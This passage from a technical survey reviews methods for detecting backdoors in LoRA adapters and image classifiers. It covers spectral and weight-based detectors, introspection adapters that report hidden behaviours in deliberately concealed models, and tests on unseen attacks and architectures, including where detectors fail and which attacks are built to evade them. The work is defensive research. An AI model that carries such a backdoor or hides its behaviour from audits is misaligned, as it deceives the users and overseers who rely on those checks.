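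An earlier version of this work summarised the combined attention updates in five numbers and reported 97% accuracy on 500 adapters. The latest version keeps the four matrices separate and covers Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for training and validation, and another 50 of each for testing. The detector made no errors on any of the three test sets.

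Those tests used the same two triggers as the training data, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with the same range of poisoning rates. According to the set-up, the adapters were also applied at the 21st layer. If they changed no other layer, the four matrices that the detector reads contained the whole backdoor, whereas ordinary adapters change many layers.

In the Llama adapters, such a backdoor can be visible directly in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of the output-matrix update and listed the 20 words or word fragments it promoted most. They scored each adapter by the position of the first entry related to "HACK", the attacker's response, or 21 if there was none. Clean adapters averaged 21, and backdoored ones averaged 20.4 at 1% poisoning, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. At 1%, the list usually did not reveal the response, but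 the 20 statistics still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones.

### Concentration or size

The two statistics that measure size, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, were the weakest signals of the five. Used alone on the training adapters, they had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis had average AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98, and the best of these three differed between model families.

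Lelle found the reverse in adapters that classify prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoored adapters accept any prompt that begins with a citation of a particular internet standard. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, statistics based on the size of the update had AUCs up to 1.000, while measures of spectral concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The best statistic was the standard deviation of the update's size across the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for their dimensions. It separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones without overlap. All the adapters were trained for 200 steps, so training length can't explain the difference.

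Both findings may be right. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' backdoor produces one fixed response, which could favour a single direction. Lelle's backdoor instead changes a decision between two labels. Lelle also measured every layer, including the feed-forward parts that follow attention, where the updates grew most. Either way, a defender can't choose one statistic in advance and expect it to work for every attack.

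Lelle's statistic also failed on a larger model of the same family. On Qwen2.5-7B, with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters, its AUC was 0.645, and none of the 19 statistics tested exceeded 0.70. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor had shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' values. On the seven-billion-parameter model, the shift was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did.

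On Llama-3.2-1B, four other statistics had an AUC of 1.000, but that comparison involved only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors has a one-in-ten chance of separating such small groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, so a few perfect scores among 19 candidates are unsurprising.

A simple behavioural check worked better in the same study. Lelle put about 40 phrases before prompts and measured whether any of them made the adapter accept unusually many attacks. The threshold from the 1.5-billion-parameter model also correctly classified all seven larger Qwen adapters tested and all four Llama adapters. The check works best when the phrases resemble the trigger. On the smallest Qwen model, the AUC fell from 1.000 to about 0.92 when they didn't, and for a trigger built from common words, the measure of outlying phrases failed completely.

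### Leaving an attack out of training

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually train and test adapter detectors on the same attacks. A defender who screens downloaded adapters doesn't know which attack to expect, so can't choose a detector specialised for it.

Sun and colleagues had already tested PEFTGuard on unseen attacks by training it on one attack against AG News, a dataset of news articles, and testing it on the others. The table gives the AUC.

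| Tested on | Trained on InsertSent | Trained on RIPPLES | Trained on Syntactic | Trained on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.996 | 0.670 | 0.845 | 0.718 |
| RIPPLES | 0.851 | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| Syntactic | 0.892 | 0.722 | 0.998 | 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | 0.965 | 0.662 | 0.986 | 1.000 |

The average AUC for unseen attacks is 0.815, so the detectors still usually rank backdoored adapters above clean ones, but the threshold for separating them often doesn't transfer. The detectors trained on RIPPLES or StyleBkd had exactly 50% accuracy on every other attack, probably because they classified all the adapters the same way. The detector trained on InsertSent had an AUC of 0.965 on StyleBkd but an accuracy of only 64%.

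Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, Z-PEFT, keeps more detail than the 20-number summary but far less than PEFTGuard. Each attention layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 heads, which work in parallel on separate blocks of the matrices. Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics for every head: the eight largest singular values and eight summaries, including concentration, entropy and kurtosis. It does this for the query update, the value update and their sum, in all 32 layers. The total is

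$$32 \times 32 \times 3 \times 16 = 49{,}152$$

numbers per adapter, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard reads. The classifier is again logistic regression. Pitzalis and colleagues expect singular values to transfer better than raw weights because they give the classifier less chance to memorise the details of one trigger.

When Z-PEFT was trained on one attack and tested on another, its average AUC was 0.872, and it beat PEFTGuard's published figure in eight of the twelve train-test pairs. The AUC varied widely, however. Between RIPPLES and Syntactic, it was only 0.60 in one direction and 0.78 in the other.

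In a second experiment, they trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. Sun and colleagues had done the same with a modified PEFTGuard. They used contrastive learning, which makes the internal representations of adapters with the same label more similar, and then averaged the weights of three classifiers. The table compares the AUCs.

| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, modified | Spectral detector, early version |
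|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Pitzalis and colleagues compare Z-PEFT with a version of PEFTGuard that they retrained themselves and stopped at a 24-hour limit, when it had made not quite three passes over the data. The modified PEFTGuard from Sun and colleagues' own paper has a slightly higher average than Z-PEFT. The training conditions may differ in other ways, but these figures don't show that singular values transfer better than raw weights. Z-PEFT does take much less time and storage. Its preparation took 31 minutes, and its features for 850 adapters fill 164 megabytes, whereas PEFTGuard's inputs would need more than three terabytes.

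The last column shows results for the five-number version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector. It does no better than chance, although it had reached 97% accuracy on its own adapters. The full 20-number version cannot run on most PADBench adapters because it needs all four attention matrices and they have only two.

Training Z-PEFT on several attacks did not make it much more accurate than training it on the best single attack, which also gives an average of about 0.94. The advantage of training on several is that the defender doesn't have to know which attack is best.

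In a third experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues pooled adapters from all the datasets, attacks, ranks and adapter types, and held out one combination at a time. The AUC was between 0.88 and 1.00 for the four AG News attacks, but 0.635 for Alpaca, where the trigger is a single strange word. If they removed only the combination they name, the same attacks on film reviews stayed in the training set, which made the AG News tests easier than they appear. In the abstract, they report tests on unseen datasets, but none of the splits they describe leaves out every adapter from one dataset.

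More varied training data can also make a detector worse. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained only on Hard adapters and left out rank 256, the AUC on that rank was 0.9999. It fell to 0.887 when they left out the same rank from the pooled collection, probably because a single linear boundary fits each kind of backdoor less well when it has to cover many.

Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set. A defender wouldn't know that number, so the AUC is the fairer measure.

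### New ranks, adapter types and base models

Changing the adapter's rank makes little difference to PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT. PEFTGuard trained at rank 256 had an AUC of at least 0.995 at all the other ranks tested, from 8 to 2,048. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one rank at a time out of training, Z-PEFT's AUC on the omitted rank was at least 0.98 up to rank 1,024 and 0.96 at rank 2,048. Lelle's single statistic is far more sensitive to rank. The threshold for rank 16 misses every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32.

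Detectors trained on some adapter types can work well on others, but both PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT failed on AdaLoRA. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA, detected backdoors with at least 99% accuracy in three other types: QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a compressed base model; LoRA+, which uses different learning rates for $A$ and $B$; and DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the weights separately. On AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, its AUC was 0.000, so every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA after training on the other four types.

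Some feature that indicates a backdoor in a LoRA adapter seems to indicate a clean adapter in AdaLoRA. A defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to reverse the scores, and both detectors classify AdaLoRA adapters almost perfectly when the training set includes such examples. An adapter's type is usually visible in its files, so a defender can at least refuse to score types that were absent from the detector's training set.

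Each new base model needs its own proxies. PEFTGuard's classifier accepts only one input size. Sun and colleagues tried shrinking the inputs from different models to a common size. This worked for models in the training set, but they leave open whether it transfers to unknown models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged their five statistics over whole adapters and found that the adapters grouped mainly by model family, while the backdoor caused a smaller shift within each group. They trained a separate detector for each family.

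### Training a model to describe the change

A score doesn't tell the defender what a suspicious adapter does. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use proxies to train a model to answer in words. They start with fine-tuned versions $M_1, \dots, M_n$ of one base model, each with a known hidden behaviour $y_i$. They then train one further adapter, $D$, to minimise

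$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus D}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $M_i \oplus D$ is the fine-tuned model with $D$ added and $q$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The aim is for $D$ to draw out the right answer from fine-tuned models it has never been combined with.

For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA adapters. Each makes the model bring a particular topic, such as basketball, into its answers only when the prompt starts with a code whose first three digits are correct. They trained $D$ on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100, without giving the trigger. Another language model scored how well each answer matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with $D$ and 1.21 without it.

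This ability transferred to a new kind of trigger. When an invisible character replaced the code, the average was 4.66 if the character was at the start of the prompt and 4.58 if it was at a random position. The ability also transferred from rank 1 to higher ranks, and to models in which fine-tuning had changed every weight, although performance on such models dropped for Qwen3-4B. It did not transfer to a different behaviour. The average was 1.25 on adapters trained on invented news stories, where the right answer was the underlying headline.

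Goel and colleagues also trained a version to name the trigger's three digits, but it got none of the 100 right on any of five base models, so a defender who learns the hidden topic still doesn't know when it will appear. They suggest that the trigger is inherently harder to recover than the topic, just as finding the password that makes a program print "yes" is harder than seeing that the program can print it.

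This method is not yet a detector because its false-alarm rate on clean adapters was not measured. All the test adapters had a hidden topic, and the question presupposes one.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on more varied behaviours, mostly with Llama-3.3-70B. Their collection has eight categories of fine-tuned models, including 100 models with backdoors. One of these introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling. A second round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

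The researchers tested the adapter on models made in quite different ways. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit them. An automated investigator that could use the adapter found the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. An attempt succeeded if at least one of ten guesses was correct. Nine other models answered harmful requests only when the requests were written in a cipher, which works much like a trigger. For these models, the adapter's reports led to the right behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, with five guesses allowed. The reports described the models' willingness to answer harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

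*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) independently tested introspection adapters on Qwen3-14B models with seven hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the behaviour and on how the model had been fine-tuned. Where the adapter gave almost no correct reports, more than 95% of its answers described behaviours that the model didn't have. Even a fluent description therefore needs to be checked by testing the model for the behaviour.

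Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new reporting adapter for each model examined. It detected some signal for all seven behaviours, but it needs the model's fine-tuning data, which the publisher of a malicious adapter is unlikely to supply.

### Fully trained models

These results don't carry over directly to a large model trained from scratch. There, the backdoor's effect is mixed with everything else the model learned, and a detector can't isolate it because there is no trusted earlier version to subtract. Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard also need a given position in the weights to mean the same thing in every model, which is usually not true when models start from different random weights.

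A fully fine-tuned copy of a public model is an intermediate case. The defender can subtract the original weights, but the difference may not have low rank. It may have thousands of small singular values, compared with eight or sixteen for an adapter. Goel and colleagues' partial success with full fine-tuning is encouraging, but it was in describing a hidden topic in small models.

Most PADBench adapters also change only the query and value matrices, so a detector's success on them is little evidence that it would find backdoors elsewhere in a network. In one of Lelle's backdoored adapters, replacing the outputs of the feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers with those of a clean adapter almost eliminated the backdoor, while doing the same for the value matrices left it largely working.

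An adapter detector doesn't check the base model. If the base contains a backdoor but the adapter is clean, a detector that reads only the adapter should pass the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues tested a related case by training an introspection adapter on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour. For two behaviours, the adapter reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had introduced them afterwards.

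## Testing on attacks the proxies did not contain

When Sun and colleagues tested adapter detectors on attacks missing from the training set, the average AUC was 0.815, compared with almost 1 on attacks it included. This drop is easier to study in image classifiers, because researchers have invented many more attacks on them and can train hundreds of small models for each attack.

An attack can be new in its trigger, its goal (which wrong answer each input should get) or its insertion method (how the backdoor gets into the weights). A random square patch in a new position is not new in any of these ways. Jumbo learning already produces thousands of such patches, so testing on more of them only measures how well the detector performs on the distribution the defender samples from.

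### Designing the split

The defender should group attacks into families by how they work and hold out whole families for testing. Published names are a poor guide to these families. Adding faint stripes to an image and blending in a faint random pattern are differently named attacks, but both lay a fixed overlay on the whole image, so both should be used for training or both held out. Warping moves pixels instead of adding to them, so it is a separate family.

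The split below uses one architecture, ResNet-18, and one dataset, CIFAR-10, throughout.

| Set | Trigger | Goal | Insertion method | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | patches and overlays | one target class | poisoned training data | 400 |
| Validation | patches and overlays | one target class | poisoned training data | 100 |
| Test: seen attacks | patches and overlays | one target class | poisoned training data | 100 |
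| Test: new trigger | warping | one target class | poisoned training data | 100 |
| Test: new goal | patches | each class becomes the next | poisoned training data | 100 |
| Test: new insertion method | patches | one target class | retraining a finished model | 100 |

Each set also has an equal number of clean models, made with the same procedure. In the last row, for example, the clean models are finished models the defender has retrained on clean data for the same number of updates. Each of the last three rows changes one thing, so a low AUC has one likely cause. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so differences between rows smaller than that mean little.

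The defender should use only the validation set to choose the number of queries, the length of training and the threshold. If the defender tries several versions of a detector and keeps the one that does best on warping, warping no longer counts as an unseen attack.

A poor result on warping could mean that the detector transferred badly or that warping is hard to detect even with examples. Training a second detector on the same number of proxies, some of them with warping backdoors, can show which explanation is right. If the first detector has an AUC of 0.85 on warping and the second reaches 0.99, the lack of warping examples lowered the AUC by 0.14. If the second reaches only 0.86, the lack of examples lowered it by just 0.01.

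Each held-out attack family needs its own score, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. AUCs of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.55 average 0.89, but an attacker who picks the fifth family will almost always evade detection. The defender should then rotate which families are held out, for instance by training on warping and overlays and testing on patches, because transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee transfer in the other.

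### New shapes, goals and insertion methods

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on all three kinds of change, using 256 backdoored models for each attack and the same architecture for proxies and targets. The table lists the AUCs, with seen attacks at the top for comparison.

| Attack | What was new | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | nothing | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Blend | nothing | >0.999 | 0.955 |
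| Apple | trigger shape | 0.967 | 0.894 |
| Corners | trigger shape | 0.987 | 0.931 |
| Diagonal | trigger shape | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Heart | trigger shape | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Watermark | trigger shape | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Each class becomes the next | goal | >0.999 | 0.986 |
| Retraining a finished model | insertion method | >0.999 | 0.989 |
| Latent backdoor | insertion method | 0.991 | 0.928 |

The new trigger shapes differ least from the triggers in the proxies. They cover many more pixels than the proxies' square triggers, which cover at most 25. But a fifth of the backdoored proxies have triggers that cover the whole image, so the new shapes fall between two sizes already in the training set. Like the proxies' triggers, they also have random pixel values in a fixed position.

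The new goal differs more from the attacks in the proxies, because the formula behind jumbo learning always produces a single target class. MNTD also had an AUC of 1.000 on electricity records, where the attack swaps the only two classes. Neural Cleanse, which looks for one class that is unusually easy to reach, did little better than chance on both image datasets. However, these backdoors may be easier for MNTD to detect. On MNIST, the version trained only on clean proxies had an AUC of 0.971 for these backdoors, compared with 0.616 for ordinary patches. A network that has to learn ten wrong answers instead of one probably differs more from a clean network.

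The first new insertion method involves training, although it is sometimes described as changing the parameters directly. The attacker uses gradients to find a trigger that suits an already trained model, reconstructs some plausible inputs from the model, adds the trigger to them and retrains. The triggers were squares of 4×4 pixels on MNIST and 8×8 on CIFAR-10. As with the proxies, the network learns to react to a small patch.

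A latent backdoor is inactive in the model the attacker releases and becomes active when a user fine-tunes the model for the task the attacker had in mind. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the proxies and the targets for that task before checking them, so they tested the detector on active backdoors with a 5×5 patch. Detecting the backdoor in the downloaded model before fine-tuning is harder. This test has an advantage over the others because the attack appeared after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD, so they can't have designed the method around it.

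On CIFAR-10, MNTD has a higher AUC on seven of the eight unseen attacks than on the patches it saw in training. These attacks were evidently easy to detect, and without a second detector trained on each one, we can't tell how much leaving them out of training reduced accuracy. The results rule out the worst case, in which MNTD had only memorised square patches and faint blends. They are much weaker evidence about triggers that are neither a fixed patch nor a fixed overlay.

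### Stripes, warping and fewer colours

Yang and colleagues used three published attacks that differ more from those in the proxies, which had only the random patches and blends of jumbo learning. SIG adds wave-like stripes to the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly and has a training mode intended to hide the backdoor from detectors. BppAttack reduces the number of colours and smooths the result with dithering, and its training procedure is also designed to make detection harder.

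Some target models also used architectures that no proxy used. The SIG results on MNIST show why these models and the rest need separate columns.

| Detector | SENet18 (seen) | ResNet18 (seen) | MobileNetV2 (unseen) | ShuffleNetV2 (unseen) | EfficientNetB0 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
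| ARCGEN | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

On the two seen architectures, MNTD and ARCGEN detected stripes about as well as blends, with AUCs differing by less than 0.005 in all four cases. This is expected if stripes are just another overlay. The litmus patterns lost accuracy, by 0.07 on SENet18 and 0.20 on ResNet18, so the same change of trigger can affect one query-based detector and not another.

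WaNet and BppAttack are a better test of transfer because the jumbo formula can't produce either. Yang and colleagues trained 64 models on traffic signs for each attack and architecture. All three detectors had AUCs between roughly 0.84 and 1.00 on the seen architectures. On the unseen ones, several AUCs were below 0.6 and one was 0.34. The detectors transferred well to new attacks but poorly to new architectures, a difference that an average over all the architectures would have hidden.

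On the two seen architectures, the litmus-pattern detector did surprisingly well on WaNet and BppAttack, neither of which was in its training set. Its AUCs were much lower, between 0.61 and 0.68, for the ordinary patches and blends it was trained on. WaNet and BppAttack may disturb a network more than a patch does, or the detector may have responded to their unusual training procedures. BppAttack uses contrastive learning and adversarial training, while the clean models in this test came from the main experiment and had ordinary training. A fair comparison would need clean models trained with each attack's procedure but without a trigger.

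### Photo filters and regularised models

Edraki and colleagues report much weaker transfer. They trained 12 CIFAR-10 models for each of three kinds of goal, using colour filters as triggers, then tested MNTD, the litmus patterns and their own detector on them. They also tested the detectors on two sets of models whose training should make them less sensitive to small changes in their input. One set was trained on images with random noise. The other, from the third round of NIST's TrojAI, had adversarial training, meaning that the models learned from images altered to fool them. The table gives accuracy, where chance is 50% on a balanced set.

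| Models | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | Edraki and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main collection | 92.5% or 64.2% | 68.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, filter triggers | 61.4% | 62.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with noise | 71.9% | 60.9% | 84.6% |
| TrojAI round 2 | 49.0% | 54.0% | 73.0% |
| TrojAI round 3, adversarially trained | 46.6% | 53.4% | 61.1% |

MNTD has two figures in the first row because Edraki and colleagues ran it both as a white-box detector, with 92.5% accuracy, and in its original black-box form, with 64.2%. They don't specify which form they used for the filters. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points on the new triggers if they used the white-box form, but by only about three if they used the black-box form, because that form was already doing badly on a collection that mixes four architectures and several goals.

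Adversarial training poses a similar problem. According to Edraki and colleagues, round 3 resembles round 2 except for how NIST trained the models, so the two rounds make a natural comparison. But MNTD and the litmus patterns were already close to chance in round 2, so their failure in round 3 is not evidence about adversarial training in particular. Only Edraki and colleagues' own detector was accurate enough in round 2 to drop much, and its accuracy fell by 12 points. They attribute the drop partly to having only five images per class and partly to how adversarial training reshapes the model's decision boundaries.

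Fewer such tests have been done on detectors that analyze a model's weights. Huster and colleagues' linear method worked on a new type of trigger in small Fashion-MNIST classifiers, as long as it sorted the weights first, but it failed on the object-detection models in TrojAI's round 13. The two tests differ in much more than the trigger, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the trigger alone.

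### What most evaluations leave out

Narrow testing is common in backdoor research. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences of every kind. More than 73% of the defences used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. Patches and blends were the most common attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

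Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that differ in where they are hidden, rather than just adding more attacks. WaNet, for example, is hard to see in the image but stands out in the network's internal features, whereas Adap-Blend is visible in the image but hard to detect in the features. Passing on five visible patches therefore shows little more than passing on one. They also advise keeping easy attacks in the test, because some defences that coped with difficult attacks failed on a simple patch.

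All the attacks in Xu and colleagues' tests change the training labels, which leaves clean-label attacks as a conspicuous gap. In these, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in ten models for each set-up and ran three detectors on them. The detectors caught successful patch attacks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a clean-label method. None of the three was trained on proxies, so this doesn't show that MNTD would miss Narcissus too.

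Repeating the tests also matters. When Abad and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times, the attack success rate after the defence varied considerably between runs for more than half of the defences. A detector has an extra source of variation, because its proxies and its own training both start from random values. Yang and colleagues reported averages over five runs.

Yu and colleagues recently proposed two detectors, DFBScanner, which reads the final layer, and a random-probing method, which feeds random features into the head. The two papers cover about 20 attacks each and mention trained detectors as earlier work. However, both compare their detector with the same seven other methods, none of which is a trained detector, so they do not fill these gaps.

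MM-BD, one of those seven, allows an indirect comparison between ARCGEN and random probing. It looks for a class whose score can rise unusually far above the others. On patch attacks, ARCGEN's AUC averaged 0.13 to 0.18 higher than MM-BD's, depending on the dataset. On Yu and colleagues' models, random probing caught 99.0% of backdoored models and MM-BD caught 35.1%. The models, attacks and measures all differ, so these figures don't show whether ARCGEN or random probing is the better detector.

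The two newer methods also depend on backdoored models made by researchers more than their descriptions suggest. Yu and colleagues used 864 backdoored and 160 clean models to choose DFBScanner's indicators and thresholds, and 485 backdoored and 85 clean models to set up random probing. These models serve as proxies even though no classifier is trained on them in the usual way, so the question of whether detection works on unseen attacks applies here too.

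Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner partly on unseen attacks by repeating the set-up with a random half of the attacks left out for each combination of dataset and architecture. The share of backdoored models that DFBScanner caught fell from 91.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, from 99.5% to 98.5% on traffic signs and from 98.6% to 96.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. These losses are small, but the test also included the attacks that had stayed in the set-up. Yu and colleagues did not report separate figures for the omitted attacks. If all the extra misses came from that half, the loss on unseen attacks was about twice as large, or six points on CIFAR-10.

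### Why an unfamiliar backdoor can look familiar

A detector can transfer if different attacks have the same side effects on a network. Yu and colleagues set out what the attacks have in common. Suppose that an image has features $h$ and the trigger changes them to $h + \delta$. For the target class $t$ to beat every other class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the final layer must satisfy

$$(w_t - w_j)^\top h + (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j) \ge \Delta,$$

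where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the classes. For a stop sign with a trigger, the first term is strongly negative when $j$ is the stop-sign class, so the other two terms have to make up the difference.

But they can do so in different proportions. Suppose the first term is −6 and the margin is 1, so the other two must add up to at least 7. In one network, the trigger contributes 3 and the bias 4. In another, the trigger contributes all 7. Queries normally don't contain the trigger, so $\delta$ is absent, but the first network still gives the target class an advantage of 4 on every query, while the second gives it none. A detector that has learned to detect this advantage will catch the first backdoor, even with a trigger it has never seen, but will miss the second unless the earlier layers have also changed in some recognisable way.

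Yu and colleagues expect the proportions to depend on the trigger. A trigger that strongly changes the features tends to pull $w_t$ towards $\delta$. A subtle trigger changes the features little, so training raises the bias or adjusts a few of the weights instead. A detector trained only on proxies with conspicuous patches would therefore learn just one of the possible traces.

Two attacks designed to be hard to detect show how much the choice of detection feature matters. Adaptive-patch makes the features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. LOTUS divides the images into groups and uses a different trigger for each. Fields and colleagues' test for a high average weight caught 43 of 44 models with Adaptive-patch but only 6 of 44 with LOTUS. Yu and colleagues' random probing caught 87 of these 88 backdoored models and flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. LOTUS barely changed the average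 weights, but the target class still responded to too many kinds of input.

Edraki and colleagues looked for common side effects of backdoors in the decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the predicted class changes. The direction of the shortest path across a boundary varies less from image to image in a backdoored network than in a clean one, both when all classes share a target and when each class has its own. Their detector finds one small change from a few images, adds it to all the others, and flags the model if most predictions change. It needs no proxies, and the shared direction probably explains why it lost only two points on colour filters.

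Changing the backdoor's goal also reversed its effect on the distance from an image to the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.918 for clean networks, 0.894 for backdoored networks with a single target, and 0.974 for backdoored networks in which each class had its own target. A detector that had learned from single-target proxies to treat short distances as suspicious would therefore rate the networks with per-class targets as less suspicious than clean ones.

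### Where transfer should break down

Transfer relies on spillover, meaning that a network trained to react to a trigger also reacts oddly to other inputs. An attacker can reduce spillover by also training the network on cases where it should not react. NIST did this in some TrojAI models by including signs that carried a trigger but kept their correct labels. A detector whose proxies lack such counterexamples has learned from backdoors with more spillover than a careful attacker would leave. A later section covers attackers who train against the detector itself.

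Changes to clean models can also cause detection errors. Noise and adversarial training alter how every network responds to unusual inputs, so a detector may flag a robust clean network or miss a backdoor whose usual traces have faded. Adding proxies with new triggers wouldn't help, because the defender would need both clean and backdoored proxies trained in the same robust way.

A third case is the bit-flip attack, in which the attacker changes a few stored bits of a finished model, usually in the final layer. The rest of the network is unchanged, so some of the side effects described above may not appear. Across 40 models backdoored this way, the average-weight test caught 24. DFBScanner caught all 40, mainly because the edited row of weights had become unusually large, and it flagged none of 20 clean models. The large weights result from how these attacks edit the layer, so an attack that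 spread its edits over earlier layers might not produce them.

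## Testing on architectures and training data the proxies did not contain

A defender with only black-box access may not know the target's architecture, and published tests give conflicting results on how much this matters. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on five architectures and tested it on a sixth. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, whichever architecture they left out. Yang and colleagues trained MNTD on three architectures and tested it on three others. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.57 for patch triggers on traffic signs, barely better than guessing.

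### Two tests of the same detector

The last column of the table describes a second experiment by Yang and colleagues, on ten classes of ImageNet.

| | Dogs and cats (first test) | Traffic signs (second test) | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 43 | 10 |
| Training architectures | five of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet | Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | ResNet18, MobileNetV2, EfficientNetB0 |
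| Proxies per architecture | 64 | 512 | 128 |
| Defender's share of the training set | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The number of proxies can't explain the conflict, because the test with the worse result had far more of them. But the dogs-and-cats test was small. Each architecture had 16 clean and 16 backdoored targets, which makes 256 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, and MNTD ranked between 208 and 230 of them correctly, depending on the architecture. An AUC of 0.85 from so few models has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between the six architectures could be due to chance. All six AUCs were above 0.8, though, which is good evidence that MNTD did much better than chance. Xu and colleagues drew the targets' attacks from the same distribution as the proxies' attacks, so only the architecture was new. They don't report an AUC for seen architectures on this task, so we don't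 know how much the change of architecture lowered it.

Another possible explanation is that close relatives of the target stayed in the training set, but the scores don't support it. ResNet-50 was among the proxies when ResNet-18 was the target, and each of the two DenseNets was among the proxies for the other. The four architectures with a close relative in the training set had an average AUC of 0.84, while MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet, which had none, reached 0.88 and 0.86.

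The gap is smaller in the ImageNet experiment. MNTD was again trained on only three architectures, and five of the eight target architectures were unseen. Three of those five were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another instead of using convolutions. MNTD's AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 with patch triggers, which overlaps with the dogs-and-cats results, and from 0.58 to 0.92 with blended triggers. So MNTD doesn't always fail on new architectures, even in tests by the researchers who reported the failure.

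Kolouri and colleagues tuned their litmus patterns on traffic-sign networks with one fixed architecture, then tested them on networks with random depths and widths. The patterns still worked within the same family, VGG or ResNet. They also transferred from one family to the other but lost some sensitivity, so the researchers advise training the patterns on the type of network to be checked.

### Different outputs from the same queries

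Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to MNTD's features, because models with different architectures give different output probabilities for the same query, whether or not they contain a backdoor. When the researchers plotted the features in two dimensions, the models formed separate clusters by architecture. The features of a model with an unseen architecture can therefore fall where the detector had no training examples.

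Suppose a detector scores each model by the probability it assigns to one class on one query. In architecture A, clean models score 0.1 and backdoored ones 0.3. In architecture B, they score 0.4 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.2 separates clean from backdoored models in A but flags every B model. The AUC within each architecture is still 1, because every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. If the defender pools the two architectures, the AUC falls to 0.75, because backdoored A models score lower than clean B models.

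A constant shift like this can't explain an AUC of 0.52 within one architecture. At that AUC, the score no longer ranks backdoored models above clean ones, so the backdoor must also change the outputs in a different way from the one the detector learned. The ranking partly reversed in one case, EfficientNetB0 traffic-sign classifiers, where the litmus patterns had an AUC of about 0.31.

### How ARCGEN aligns the features

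ARCGEN, the detector that Yang and colleagues built to solve this problem, has four additions to MNTD's design.

**Alignment layers.** MNTD can only adjust its queries and its classifier. ARCGEN inserts two trainable layers between the target's outputs and the classifier. If $p$ is the list of output probabilities for all the queries, the features are

$$e = \mathrm{al}(p),$$

where $\mathrm{al}$ first expands the list to four times its length and then reduces it to the original length. For ten queries to a ten-class model, that means 100 numbers, then 400, then 100 again. The classifier computes its score from $e$, and its loss $L_{\text{det}}$ is the usual penalty for labelling proxies wrongly.

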